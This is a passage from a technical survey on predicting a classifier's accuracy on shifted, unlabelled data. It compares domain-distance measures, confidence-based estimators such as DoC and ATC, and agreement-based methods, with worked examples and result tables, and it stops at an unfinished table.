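In *To Annotate or Not?* (2019), Elsahar and Gallé developed the method for text classifiers. A company that runs such a classifier has the same problem as the camera operator whenever a new kind of text arrives, because labelling a new test set each time is slow and expensive. The survey *Domain Divergences* (2020) reports that earlier researchers had tried to predict the loss of accuracy from simple word-level features. Elsahar and Gallé instead used measures that suit modern neural networks.

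They worked on two tasks. One was to decide whether a review is positive or negative, with reviews from 23 domains, such as different product categories. The other was to label the parts of speech in eight kinds of text. Training on one domain and testing on another gave 506 shifts for the first task and 56 for the second. For each trained classifier, they measured the shift and the drop in accuracy on several labelled domains and fitted a straight line to the results. They then used the line to predict the drop on another domain from its measured shift alone.

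One of the measures was proxy A-distance (PAD), which depends on how easily a second classifier can tell old data from new. This domain classifier sees examples from both sources and learns to guess where each one came from. If its error rate is $\varepsilon$, then

$$\mathrm{PAD}=1-2\varepsilon.$$

A domain classifier that can only guess has an error rate of 0.5, so PAD is 0. One that never makes a mistake gives a PAD of 1. If it recognises 900 of 1,000 old examples and 900 of 1,000 new ones, its error rate is 0.1 and PAD is 0.8. (The definition of $\varepsilon$ printed in the paper works out as an accuracy, which would make PAD fall as the domains move apart.)

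PAD approximates a quantity from learning theory. Let $h(x)=1$ mean that the domain classifier guesses "old". With equal numbers of old and new examples,

$$1-2\varepsilon=\Pr_{\text{old}}[h(x)=1]-\Pr_{\text{new}}[h(x)=1].$$

Theorists define the distance between the original and new data as the largest such difference that any domain classifier of a given kind could achieve, and use it to bound the original classifier's error on the new data. The bound is only an upper limit, so the error can be low even when the distance is large.

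Elsahar and Gallé also tried a variant, PAD*, whose domain classifier takes features from the text classifier's last layer instead of raw text. They expected these features to omit differences that don't matter for the task. Another measure was the drop in average confidence from the old data to the new. The table gives the mean absolute error (MAE), which is the average size of the errors in the predicted accuracy drops, in percentage points. The constant guess always predicts the average drop on the labelled domains.

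| Measure | Reviews | Parts of speech | Reviews with added tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant guess | 5.2 | 1.06 | 4.35 |
| PAD | 2.51 | 1.24 | 4.35 |
| PAD* | 2.15 | 0.89 | 4.6 |
| Drop in average confidence | 2.85 | 0.89 | 2.88 |

PAD* did best on reviews and tied for best on parts of speech. Elsahar and Gallé write that all their measures improved significantly on the constant guess, but on parts of speech PAD did worse than that guess.

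The last column comes from a test designed to make PAD fail. Elsahar and Gallé added one tag to the start of every old review and a different tag to the start of every new one. The tags are unrelated to whether a review is positive, but they make the domains trivial to tell apart, so PAD was 1 for every pair. A line fitted to a measure that never varies can only predict the average drop, so PAD did exactly as well as the constant guess. PAD* also failed, though less badly when the text classifier had more layers, perhaps because the later layers learned to ignore the tag. The confidence measure was barely affected.

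### From an average score to an error rate

Techapanurak and Okatani applied the same idea to images, with OOD scores as the measures of shift. For a set of $n$ images, they computed the average score $\bar s$ and the error rate

$$\overline{\mathrm{err}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}(y_i\neq t_i),$$

where $y_i$ is the classifier's prediction, $t_i$ is the correct class, and $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The paper prints an equals sign inside the brackets, which would count the correct answers. They then trained a regressor $f$, a small two-layer neural network, so that $f(\bar s)$ came close to $\overline{\mathrm{err}}$ on sets with known labels.

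Suppose the regressor is a straight line fitted to three labelled sets with average MSP scores of −0.8, −0.6 and −0.4 and error rates of 25%, 45% and 65%. For an unlabelled set with an average score of −0.5, the line predicts an error rate of 55%. If the operator has set the limit at 50%, the system raises an alarm. If the true error rate is 60%, the prediction is off by 5 percentage points.

The ImageNet test used 12,000 validation images, divided into three groups without overlap. One group of 5,000 stayed clean, 2,000 images were used to make sets for fitting the regressor, and the other 5,000 were used to make test sets. The 19 corruption types were also divided at random, six for fitting and 13 for testing. With five severity levels each, this gave 30 sets for fitting (20 for training the regressor and ten for validation) and 65 for testing. The procedure was repeated with 20 random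 divisions of the types. The regressor was therefore fitted without the test images or the exact test corruptions. Chance variation was small, since the error rate on 5,000 random images has a standard deviation of at most 0.7 percentage points.

A second test used 46 classes of food from the Food-101 dataset. Here Techapanurak and Okatani could compare networks trained from random weights with networks pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on food. All the classifiers were versions of ResNet-50.

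Besides MSP, Monte Carlo dropout, cosine similarity and Mahalanobis distance, they tested a variant of ODIN. This method first changes each pixel slightly in the direction that most raises the top probability. It then divides the logits by a temperature $T$, here 1,000, before applying the softmax and taking the top probability. At such a high temperature, the probability of class $k$ out of $K$ classes is approximately

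$$p_k\approx\frac{1}{K}\left(1+\frac{f_k-\bar f}{T}\right),$$

where $\bar f$ is the average logit. The score then depends on how far the top logit stands above the average of all classes. With 1,000 classes, a close second hardly changes that average, so ODIN loses most of the information about ties that makes MSP useful for finding mistakes.

They used the version of PAD based on the network's features because it had done best on text. Their Mahalanobis score summed the distances at several layers of the network.

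### Results on corrupted images

The table gives the mean absolute error in percentage points, averaged over the 20 random divisions.

| Score | ImageNet | Food, from scratch | Food, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 3.8 | 6.6 | 6.1 |
| MC dropout | 4.0 | 15.3 | 5.8 |
| MSP | 4.6 | 15.8 | 6.4 |
| ODIN variant | 9.1 | 14.7 | 8.9 |
| PAD | 11.0 | 16.3 | 17.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 15.1 | 15.3 | 15.6 |

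On ImageNet, the results of the three leading scores differed from each other by about as much as each varied from one division of the corruption types to another (a standard deviation of 0.7 to 0.9 points). MSP made more large misses than cosine. Its root mean squared error, which gives large misses more weight, was 6.3 points, compared with 4.7 for cosine.

Cosine and MC dropout each required its own network, so each score predicted the mistakes of a slightly different classifier. The cosine network was less accurate on clean ImageNet images, at 72.4% compared with 74.6% for the standard network. An operator would have to decide whether a better warning is worth the extra mistakes, or run the cosine network alongside the standard one. These results would not apply directly to that combined setup.

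On food, how the network was trained mattered more than the choice between MSP and cosine. MSP's predictions of the error rate were off by 15.8 points with a network trained from scratch but by only 6.4 with a fine-tuned one. The difference in accuracy seems too small to explain this, since fine-tuning raised the standard network's accuracy on clean food images only from 83.4% to 87.5%. Techapanurak and Okatani cite earlier evidence that pretraining makes a network's confidence a better guide to its accuracy and makes the network more robust to covariate shift. The cause may be the amount of training data. The networks trained from scratch were trained on 36,800 food images, whereas ImageNet has almost 1.3 million training images, and MSP worked well on ImageNet without pretraining.

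Cosine was the exception, because it did nearly as well with a network trained from scratch as with a fine-tuned one. In this experiment, it is the safest choice for someone who has to train a network on a small dataset. With a fine-tuned network, MC dropout did slightly better, and plain MSP was only 0.3 points behind cosine.

### Distance moved and mistakes made

Mahalanobis distance and PAD did badly both on ImageNet and with fine-tuned food networks, where cosine, MC dropout and MSP did well. Techapanurak and Okatani's explanation is that images can change without the network losing accuracy. Mahalanobis distance works like an anomaly detector, so it can give an image a high out-of-distribution score even when the network still classifies it correctly.

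If a set of brightened images and a set of noisy ones have the same average score, the regressor must predict the same error rate for both. If their true error rates are $e_1$ and $e_2$, its mean absolute error on the pair cannot be below $|e_1-e_2|/2$. With true rates of 30% and 70%, for example, the mean absolute error is at least 20 percentage points.

Plots of error rate against average score show how often this happens. Techapanurak and Okatani drew one for each type of score, with a dot for each of the 95 combinations of corruption type and severity. For a good score, the dots lie in a narrow band, so a given average corresponds to roughly one error rate whatever the corruption. The dots for Mahalanobis distance were widely scattered. A better regressor would not help much with such a score, because the average doesn't contain the information needed to separate the brightened images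 from the noisy ones.

PAD also cannot rise above 1, a weakness that the tagged reviews had exposed. If a domain classifier can recognise a corruption perfectly at level 2, PAD is the same at levels 2 and 5, although the image classifier's error may have doubled. Image corruptions often leave a consistent trace, such as the same grain in every picture, which might affect PAD as the tag did. Techapanurak and Okatani did not test whether this caused PAD's poor results.

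MSP is more directly related to mistakes, since it changes only when the class probabilities do. These probabilities can be too high, but if they are too high by a similar amount under most corruptions, the regressor can learn to correct for the excess.

### From Amazon's photographs to other cameras

Corruptions made by a program may not resemble what happens to real images, so Techapanurak and Okatani tried the method on Office-31, which has the same 31 classes in three domains: product pictures from Amazon, photographs from a digital SLR camera, and webcam images. They trained the classifiers on the Amazon pictures, fitted the regressor on corrupted Amazon pictures, and then predicted the error on small sets of SLR and webcam images. If this worked, an operator could prepare for a real change of camera without any labelled images from the new one.

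The table shows the mean absolute error with fine-tuned networks for sets of different sizes. The last column, calculated from the published accuracies, shows a simple alternative that assumes the error rate on each new camera is the same as on clean Amazon pictures. This column covers the whole SLR and webcam collections, and the PAD entry assumes that PAD used the standard network.

| Score | 30 images | 50 images | 100 images | Whole collection | Assuming no change |
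|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 9.5 | 8.5 | 7.9 | 7.5 | 16.8 |
| Mahalanobis | 9.1 | 7.9 | 7.4 | 7.5 | 12.4 |
| MC dropout | 10.0 | 9.3 | 8.8 | 9.2 | 10.6 |
| MSP | 10.9 | 10.6 | 10.2 | 10.0 | 12.4 |
| ODIN variant | 13.5 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 12.7 | 12.4 |
| PAD | 13.9 | 16.8 | 18.7 | 19.1 | 12.4 |

MSP and MC dropout predicted the error rate only slightly better than assuming no change, and PAD did much worse. Cosine more than halved the prediction error, but its network also lost the most accuracy on the new cameras, so there was a larger change to predict.

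Increasing the set size from 30 images to the whole collection improved MSP's predictions by only 0.9 points, although chance alone makes the fraction of mistakes in 50 images vary by several points. Most of the remaining prediction error must therefore be systematic. The relation between average MSP and classification error was different on corrupted Amazon pictures than on images from other cameras, and collecting more images cannot correct that.

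PAD's predictions got worse with more images. A likely reason is that a domain classifier with more examples learns to separate the domains better, so PAD rises and the regressor predicts more mistakes. The results for the networks trained from scratch fit this explanation. These networks classified only 7% to 11% of the SLR and webcam images correctly, so a higher predicted error was closer to the truth, and PAD's prediction error fell from 13.1 points with 30 images to 6.3 with the whole collection. If the explanation is right, PAD depends partly on how many images the operator collects.

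The collapse of these networks also makes their other results hard to use. Cosine's prediction error was 5.6 points with sets of 50 images, lower than after fine-tuning, but predicting that a classifier has failed almost completely is easier than distinguishing a 20% error rate from a 30% one. Even on this easier task, the prediction error was 12.1 points for MSP and 18.8 for Mahalanobis distance.

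With fine-tuned networks, Mahalanobis distance was among the best scores, although it did poorly on ImageNet and food. Techapanurak and Okatani regard this as a coincidence. In their plot, the corrupted Amazon sets were again widely scattered, with very different error rates at similar distances. The SLR and webcam sets happened to fall near the regressor's predictions, but another domain could easily have fallen elsewhere. Their explanation is convincing because the experiment has only two new domains, no matter how many small sets they are divided into.

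### Ensembles

Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks often gives better uncertainty estimates than using a single network. Techapanurak and Okatani repeated the corruption tests with ensembles of five networks.

| Score | ImageNet | Food, from scratch | Food, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, one network | 4.6 | 15.8 | 6.4 |
| MSP, five networks | 4.0 | 12.9 | 5.6 |
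| Cosine, one network | 3.8 | 6.6 | 6.1 |
| Cosine, five networks | 4.2 | 7.3 | 6.4 |

Ensembles improved MSP everywhere but made cosine slightly worse, for reasons that Techapanurak and Okatani say are unclear. They conclude that cosine is still better than even ensembles, which is clearly true for networks trained from scratch. But for fine-tuned food networks, the MSP ensemble beat a single cosine network, and on ImageNet the two were only 0.2 points apart. On Office-31, with fine-tuned networks and sets of 50 images, an ensemble that used entropy, $-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$, as its score also beat cosine, by 7.5 points to 8.5. Entropy is high when the probability is spread over many classes.

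Techapanurak and Okatani proposed the cosine score themselves, in *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection*. It has no settings to tune on OOD examples, which is an advantage when the next shift is unknown. But an independent test of its lead over other scores would be stronger evidence than another result from the same group.

### What a constant guess would achieve

Elsahar and Gallé reported how well a constant guess would do, but Techapanurak and Okatani did not. Without that baseline, one can't tell whether a score whose predictions miss by 15 points carries a little information about the error rate or none.

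*If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) lists AlexNet's error rates on all 19 corruption types, each averaged over the five severity levels. Always guessing the mean of these averages, 78%, would miss them by 8 points. It would miss the error rates at individual severity levels by more, because each average combines mild and severe cases, so 8 points is a rough minimum. ResNet-50's published error rates vary at least as widely between the types for which both networks' figures are given above.

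On ImageNet, cosine, MC dropout and MSP missed by 4 points, which is therefore well below what a constant guess could plausibly achieve. Mahalanobis distance missed by 15.1 points and may have done no better than a constant guess. The same may be true of every score except cosine on the food networks trained from scratch, where they missed by 14 to 17 points. Scores that work in such different ways would be expected to give similar results if none of them carried much information for the regressor.

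Dividing the corruption types at random also made the task easier than it looks. Four of the 19 types are kinds of noise, and about 82% of random divisions put at least one of them among the six used for fitting. The regressor had therefore usually been fitted on something similar to the noise it was tested on, and the same holds for blur. An operator can't count on the next problem resembling one in the fitting data.

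### Later tests, in which some distances did well

Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, came closest to repeating the experiment. They used 12 ImageNet classifiers with different designs and training methods. For each measure of shift, they fitted a straight line to predict the loss of accuracy and tested it on held-out corruptions. They kept similar corruptions in the same group, so that the held-out corruptions were not closely similar to those used to fit the line.

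One of their measures was the Fréchet distance, which compares the features of a whole set with those of ordinary images. If the two sets of features have means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$, it is

$$\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2+\operatorname{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right).$$

The first term grows as the features move, and the second grows as their spread changes. *CAME* (2023) describes earlier work that used this distance for the same purpose, with a regressor fitted to many synthetic test sets.

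On the held-out corruptions, accuracy predicted from the Fréchet distance was off by 3.9 points on average, the same as for the best confidence measure. Assuming no loss of accuracy gave an error of 33 points, and using the average confidence as the predicted accuracy gave an error of 7.6 points. Distances from a domain classifier, which include PAD, also did better than using the average confidence.

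The failure of Mahalanobis distance and PAD therefore does not show that every distance fails on corrupted images. Differences between the two experiments might explain the contrast. The Fréchet distance compares whole sets, while the average Mahalanobis score measures each image's distance to the nearest class centre. Guillory and colleagues also fitted straight lines, whereas Techapanurak and Okatani trained a more flexible regressor on only about 20 sets. On shifts not produced by corruption programs, however, Guillory and colleagues found that domain-classifier distances did not predict accuracy significantly better than assuming no loss.

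*Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (2020) measured how far the mean and spread of a ResNet-50's features moved, layer by layer, under each corruption in ImageNet-C. Within a single corruption type, a line fitted to this distance predicted accuracy to within 1 or 2 points. A line fitted on one type and applied to another in the same family, such as a different kind of noise, was off by 5 to 15 points, usually with a systematic offset. This agrees with the wide scatter in Techapanurak and Okatani's plots, since a distance can follow severity closely within each corruption type but correspond to different error rates across types.

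The same paper also links distances to mistakes. ResNet-50 normalizes its features with means and variances recorded during training. Replacing these with values from the corrupted images lowered its mean corruption error from 76.7 to 62.2, so part of the shift in the features was causing mistakes. The replacement also changes how the distance relates to the error, so an operator who adapts the network this way would have to refit the regressor.

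*Energy-based Automated Model Evaluation* (Peng, Zou and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to average energy. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in accuracy between corrupted sets that a straight line accounts for. A value of 1 means all the sets lie exactly on the line. TinyImageNet is a smaller, 200-class version of ImageNet.

| Measure | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
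|---|---|---|---|
| Average energy | 0.957 | 0.963 | 0.964 |
| Average MSP | 0.954 | 0.931 | 0.766 |
| Average entropy | 0.955 | 0.911 | 0.730 |
| Fréchet distance | 0.901 | 0.878 | 0.816 |

All four measures did well on CIFAR-10. On TinyImageNet, average energy was far ahead and the Fréchet distance beat MSP, so confidence did not always beat distance either. These figures describe how well a line fits the corrupted sets, an easier test than predicting the error on corruption types held out from the fit. When Peng and colleagues applied their CIFAR-10 lines to sets of real photographs from other sources, predictions from average energy were off by 2.9 points and those from MSP by 8.6.

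Energy's success is a little surprising, since an image can be scored as familiar even when two classes tie. But the average score only has to rise as mistakes become more common in a set. Scores for single images can still be misleading, so a good estimate of the set's error rate may not help to find the individual mistakes.

Peng and colleagues preferred another measure, which they call meta-distribution energy. For a set of $N$ images with energies $E_i$, their formula simplifies to

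$$\mathrm{MDE}=\log\sum_{i=1}^{N}e^{E_i}-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}E_i.$$

This measure reached an $R^2$ between 0.966 and 0.977 on the three datasets. Unlike the average energy, it does not change if every image's energy rises by the same amount, because both of its terms then rise equally. It therefore measures how unevenly the energies are spread, not how high they are. It also grows with the number of images, so the sets used for fitting and testing should be the same size.

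### The need for labelled sets

Every such regressor needs several sets with known error rates. *Characterizing and Measuring Linguistic Dataset Drift* (2023) raises this as an objection in language processing, where each set may have to come from a different source with its own labels. Elsahar and Gallé found that three labelled domains were enough for an acceptable prediction error on reviews. These sets are even easier to get for images, because anyone with one labelled set can corrupt it in many ways and keep the labels. However, the regressor then learns only from changes that a program can imitate, and the results on Office-31 suggest that this can leave a substantial systematic error.

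A fitted regressor is also specific to one classifier. Replacing the network changes both the scores and the mistakes, so the operator has to recompute them on the corrupted sets and refit. *Learning to Evaluate* (2026) tries to reduce this work by training an evaluator across many classifiers, so that it can adapt to a new one in a few steps on labelled data. *ODD* (2025) gives the domain classifier a more limited role than PAD does, using it to measure the overlap between old and new data as part of computing a bound on the error. Other estimators don't need a fitted regressor. For example, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026), adjust the classifier's confidence on ordinary labelled images, then estimate accuracy directly from its confidence on the new ones.

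## Estimating error without labels from confidence, thresholds and agreement

Unlike Techapanurak and Okatani's regressor, some estimators need only labelled clean images and a batch of unlabelled new ones. The simplest uses the classifier's own probabilities without correcting them.

Write $c(x)$ for the maximum softmax probability, the classifier's confidence in its answer for image $x$. A classifier is calibrated on a set of images if, for every value $p$, a fraction $p$ of the answers given with confidence $p$ are right. Averaging over all values of confidence gives

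$$\text{accuracy}=\mathbb{E}\big[\Pr(\text{correct}\mid c(x))\big]=\mathbb{E}[c(x)].$$

If a classifier is calibrated on a set of images, its average confidence on that set equals its accuracy and can be computed without labels. Calibration on clean images does not guarantee calibration on foggy ones. Average confidence can also equal accuracy on a set where the classifier is miscalibrated, because overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel. For example, if half the answers have a confidence of 0.9 and half 0.5, but 70% of each half are right, average confidence and accuracy are both 0.7.

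### Calibration as corruption gets worse

The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the images into bins $B_b$ of similar confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence in each bin:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{|B_b|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_b)-\text{conf}(B_b)\big|.$$

Average confidence differs from accuracy by at most the expected calibration error (ECE), because gaps between confidence and accuracy in opposite directions can cancel in the overall average but not in the ECE. Studies of calibration therefore also show how far one can trust average confidence as an estimate of accuracy.

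Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested small and medium-sized ResNets on 16 corruption types at five severities and found that accuracy and calibration both worsened as severity rose. They compared a standard network with three remedies: temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout and an ensemble of ten separately trained networks. Temperature scaling divides all logits by a single number, chosen to make the network well calibrated on clean images. The table gives the median and upper-quartile ECE across the corrupted sets, in percentage points.

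| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 3.4 | 17.4 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
| Ensemble of ten | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

Temperature scaling worked well for mild corruption but much less well for severe corruption. Its single parameter, chosen on clean images, can remove the overconfidence on those images but not the extra overconfidence that corruption adds. Ensembles were the most robust to corruption, and five networks gave most of the benefit. Making a single network larger did not help.

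Ensembles do not always help. Lu, Osband and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts*, combined 1, 3, 10 and 30 ResNet-50s and found that larger ensembles had higher calibration error on ImageNet-C. A likely reason is that averaging lowers confidence, which improves calibration if the members are overconfident but worsens it otherwise. Temperatures tuned on clean images also generally did not help their models on corrupted ones.

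*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three recent network designs (ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT) with three older ones on all 95 combinations of corruption and severity in ImageNet-C. The older networks became more overconfident as severity rose. The recent ones were underconfident on clean images, and their ECE fell with severity because corruption lowered their accuracy faster than their confidence, bringing the two closer together. ConvNeXt, for example, classified 86.2% of clean images correctly and had an ECE of 9.4 points. If it was underconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence on those images was about 77%.

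If a network is underconfident on clean images, a correction learned on those images can make its calibration worse on corrupted ones. Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's expected calibration error (ECE) on clean images from 9.4 points to 1.6. But it raised EVA's ECE by 1.8 points at corruption severity 4 and by 3.4 points at severity 5, compared with no correction. The correction raises confidence to match accuracy on clean images, and that confidence is too high under heavy corruption.

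Recent pretrained networks are not always underconfident, though. In *Beyond Accuracy* (August 2026), Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues reported on 16 pretrained networks for satellite images, with simulated cloud among the corruptions. On two datasets where every network received the same colour images, networks pretrained on satellite or aerial pictures had an average ECE of 2.3 points on clean images and 44 points under cloud at severity 3. For networks pretrained on ordinary photographs, the average rose from 2.4 points to 25. Neither temperature scaling nor ensembles could offset the increase. A third method roughly halved the ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images. An operator could therefore hardly have predicted from calibration on clean images which group would be more overconfident under cloud.

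### Average confidence, its difference and a threshold

Call the accuracy on clean images $A$, the average confidence on them $C$, and the average confidence on the new images $C'$. The first estimator predicts that the new accuracy is $C'$. Guillory and colleagues proposed the difference of confidences (DoC), which assumes that accuracy falls by as much as average confidence does:

$$\hat A_{\text{DoC}}=A-(C-C').$$

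*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) presents average thresholded confidence (ATC), which counts images instead of averaging confidence. ATC uses clean labelled images to set a threshold $t$ so that the share of those images with confidence below $t$ equals the error rate on them. It then predicts accuracy on the new images as the share with confidence of at least $t$.

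Suppose a classifier has an average confidence of 0.80 and an accuracy of 0.76 on 100 clean images. On 100 corrupted images, its average confidence is 0.60 and its accuracy, which the operator doesn't know, is 0.40. ATC can't be calculated from these averages alone, so the table uses an invented distribution that matches them.

| Confidence | Clean images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 64 | 16 |
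| 0.80 | 12 | 28 |
| 0.40 | 24 | 56 |

Average confidence predicts an accuracy of 60% on the corrupted images, which is 20 points too high. DoC predicts 0.76 − (0.80 − 0.60) = 0.56, or 56%. It corrects for the 4 points of overconfidence on clean images, but overconfidence on the corrupted images is 20 points, so its estimate is still 16 points too high. ATC uses a threshold of 0.5 because 24 clean images fall below it, matching the 24 mistakes. On the corrupted images, 44 lie above the threshold, so ATC predicts 44%.

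ATC did best here because of the distribution in the table. If all 100 corrupted images had a confidence of exactly 0.60, the average would be unchanged, but every image would pass the threshold of 0.5 and ATC would predict 100%. Its error has a simple form:

$$\hat A_{\text{ATC}}-A'=\Pr(\text{wrong},\,c\ge t)-\Pr(\text{right},\,c<t),$$

where $A'$ is the true accuracy on the new images. ATC is exact when confident mistakes are as common as doubtful right answers. The choice of threshold guarantees this balance on clean images, and ATC relies on corruption leaving it intact.

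Garg and colleagues studied a simple case in which the balance holds. Their classifier uses one reliable cue and one misleading cue. ATC predicts accuracy correctly when the only change is in the share of images where the misleading cue points to the right class. If the reliable cue also becomes weaker than in training, ATC overestimates accuracy. Loss of contrast might well have that effect on a real classifier, although their model is too simple to show it.

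In their experiments, ATC's estimates were clearly the most accurate. The table gives the average error of the predicted accuracy, in percentage points, for a DenseNet-121 after temperature scaling. The disagreement column uses a second network, trained separately on the same data, and counts every image on which the two networks differ as a mistake.

| New images | Average confidence | DoC | Disagreement | ATC |
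|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 11.9 | 11.1 | 6.6 | 4.3 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 13.1 | 10.1 | 9.9 | 4.8 |
| ImageNet-C | 8.5 | 7.9 | 6.3 | 2.5 |
| ImageNet, newly collected photographs | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 2.2 |
| Living-17, unfamiliar subtypes of known classes | 26.1 | 25.7 | 23.5 | 14.5 |

ATC's error estimates were off by less than 5 points on the corrupted images, without using any labels from them. On Living-17, where a known class might appear as a kind of animal absent from training, they were off by 14.5 points. These were still the best estimates for that dataset, but they are too inaccurate for most purposes.

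Temperature scaling mattered a great deal for average confidence, which had an error of 24.6 points on ImageNet-C without it. Garg and colleagues also tested a version of ATC that uses entropy instead of the top probability. Temperature scaling nearly doubled that version's error on ImageNet-C, from 2.6 points to 4.9, so the score and temperature scaling have to be tested together.

A line fitted on corrupted sets with known accuracy can also be used to predict accuracy from DoC. On shifts not made by corruption programs, Guillory and colleagues found that estimates of accuracy were off by an average of 9.2 points using average confidence, 7.2 using DoC alone and 5.0 using DoC with the fitted line. But DoC was less accurate than average confidence on two of eight corruption types, defocus blur and Gaussian blur. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because a classifier got them wrong,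 the estimate from the fitted line was off by 39 points.

These tests used older networks, most of them overconfident. DoC adds the gap $A-C$ on clean images to the average confidence on the new images, so for a network as underconfident as ConvNeXt it would add about 9 points. If corruption closed the gap, average confidence would equal accuracy and DoC would overestimate accuracy by about 9 points. An operator with a recent network should therefore check the direction of the gap, and how it changes on a few artificially corrupted images, before choosing between DoC and average confidence.

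### Agreement between networks

Counting disagreements between two networks requires no probabilities, but it misses errors where both networks give the same wrong answer. Suppose both are wrong about the same 40 of 100 images and give the same wrong answer for 25 of them. They disagree on 15 images, so the estimated error is 15% when the true error is 40%. In *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026) raise this objection for radar, since two detectors with the same design and training data are likely to make the same mistakes when conditions change.

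Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way to use agreement without assuming that it equals accuracy. Earlier researchers had plotted many classifiers' accuracy on shifted images against their accuracy on ordinary ones and found that the points often fall on a straight line. The line is straightest after a probit transformation, $\Phi^{-1}$, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. Baek and colleagues plotted agreement between pairs of networks in the same way and found that wherever the accuracies formed a line, the agreements did too, with nearly the same slope and intercept.

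This gives a method that needs labels only for the ordinary images. One measures how often each pair of networks agrees on ordinary images and on the new ones, and fits the line

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{agreement on new})=a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{agreement on ordinary})+b.$$

The same equation can then be used to predict a network's accuracy on the new images from its accuracy on ordinary ones. For fog in CIFAR-10-C, the fitted agreement line had $a=0.870$ and $b=-0.239$. A network with 95% accuracy on ordinary images has $\Phi^{-1}(0.95)=1.645$, so the line gives 1.192, or 88.3% accuracy. The line fitted to the true accuracies has a slope of 0.834 and an intercept of −0.228, and gives 87.4%.

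The line describes the typical network, and a given network may lie above or below it. A refined version, ALine-D, therefore also uses how often that network agrees with the others on the new images. Write $\alpha_h$ and $\alpha'_h$ for the transformed accuracies of network $h$ on ordinary and new images, and $g_{hj}$ and $g'_{hj}$ for its transformed agreement with network $j$. Each pair then provides an equation:

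$$\frac{\alpha'_h+\alpha'_j}{2}=g'_{hj}+a\left(\frac{\alpha_h+\alpha_j}{2}-g_{hj}\right).$$

Only the two accuracies on the left are unknown. Three or more networks give enough equations to solve for every network's accuracy by least squares.

The table compares average errors in predicted accuracy, in percentage points. Camelyon17 contains images of cancer tissue, and iWildCam contains camera-trap pictures of animals.

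| New images | ALine-D | ATC | Average confidence | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, fog | 1.5 | 1.8 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-10-C, snow | 1.3 | 1.3 | 5.9 | 2.6 |
| Camelyon17 | 5.5 | 11.9 | 13.3 | 6.8 |
| iWildCam | 5.0 | 12.1 | 4.5 | 7.4 |

ALine-D was hardly better than ATC on fog and snow. Its more useful advantage is that an operator can tell without labels when its estimates may be unreliable, by checking whether the agreements form a clear line. On Camelyon17 and iWildCam they did not ($R^2$ was 0.23 and 0.42), and neither did the accuracies. Baek and colleagues note that ALine-D still beat earlier methods on these datasets, but average confidence was slightly better on iWildCam.

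The experiments with CIFAR-10 used more than 150 networks, far more than the operator of one camera would have. The operator can instead use copies of a single network saved at different points in its training. With these copies, the estimates were off by an average of 2.2 percentage points on a newly collected version of CIFAR-10 and 3.6 on one of ImageNet. It is still unclear why the two lines coincide. They did not coincide for other kinds of classifier, such as random forests, so the method relies on a pattern observed in neural networks.

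Disagreement between networks can also be used to measure how difficult each image is. Şimşek, Hall and Sagun (2022), in *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples*, averaged the class probabilities of several networks and used the entropy of the result, averaged over training, as the measure. Newly collected versions of CIFAR-10 contained a smaller share of easy images than the original test set. Grouping images by difficulty let Şimşek and colleagues estimate accuracy on the new versions using only labels from the original test set.

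### How predictions spread over the classes

Image corruption may push a classifier towards one class, such as predicting "van" for anything grey. If it makes these predictions with high confidence, average confidence stays high even if many of them are wrong. Some estimators therefore also use the distribution of predicted classes across the whole set.

The table $P$ holds the predicted probabilities, with one row for each of $n$ images and one column for each of $k$ classes. Its nuclear norm, $\lVert P\rVert_*$, is the sum of its singular values, which measure how much the rows extend in independent directions. Dividing the norm by $\sqrt{\min(n,k)\,n}$ gives a score of at most 1, which is high only if the predictions are both confident and varied.

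MaNo first turns the logits into a table $Q$ of positive numbers that add up to one in each row. It uses the softmax if predictions are confident on average, and otherwise a gentler function that exaggerates differences less. The score is then

$$\text{MaNo}=\Big(\frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i,j}Q_{ij}^4\Big)^{1/4}.$$

A third approach uses optimal transport. It assigns class labels to the rows of $P$ in the proportions expected from training, making the average distance between the labels and the predicted probabilities as small as possible. This average distance is the estimated error rate. Zang and colleagues use this method for radar because average confidence ignores how the predictions are distributed among classes.

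Four images and two equally common classes are enough to show the differences. For simplicity, $Q$ is the same as $P$ here.

| Predictions | Average confidence | MaNo | Nuclear norm | Error estimated by transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
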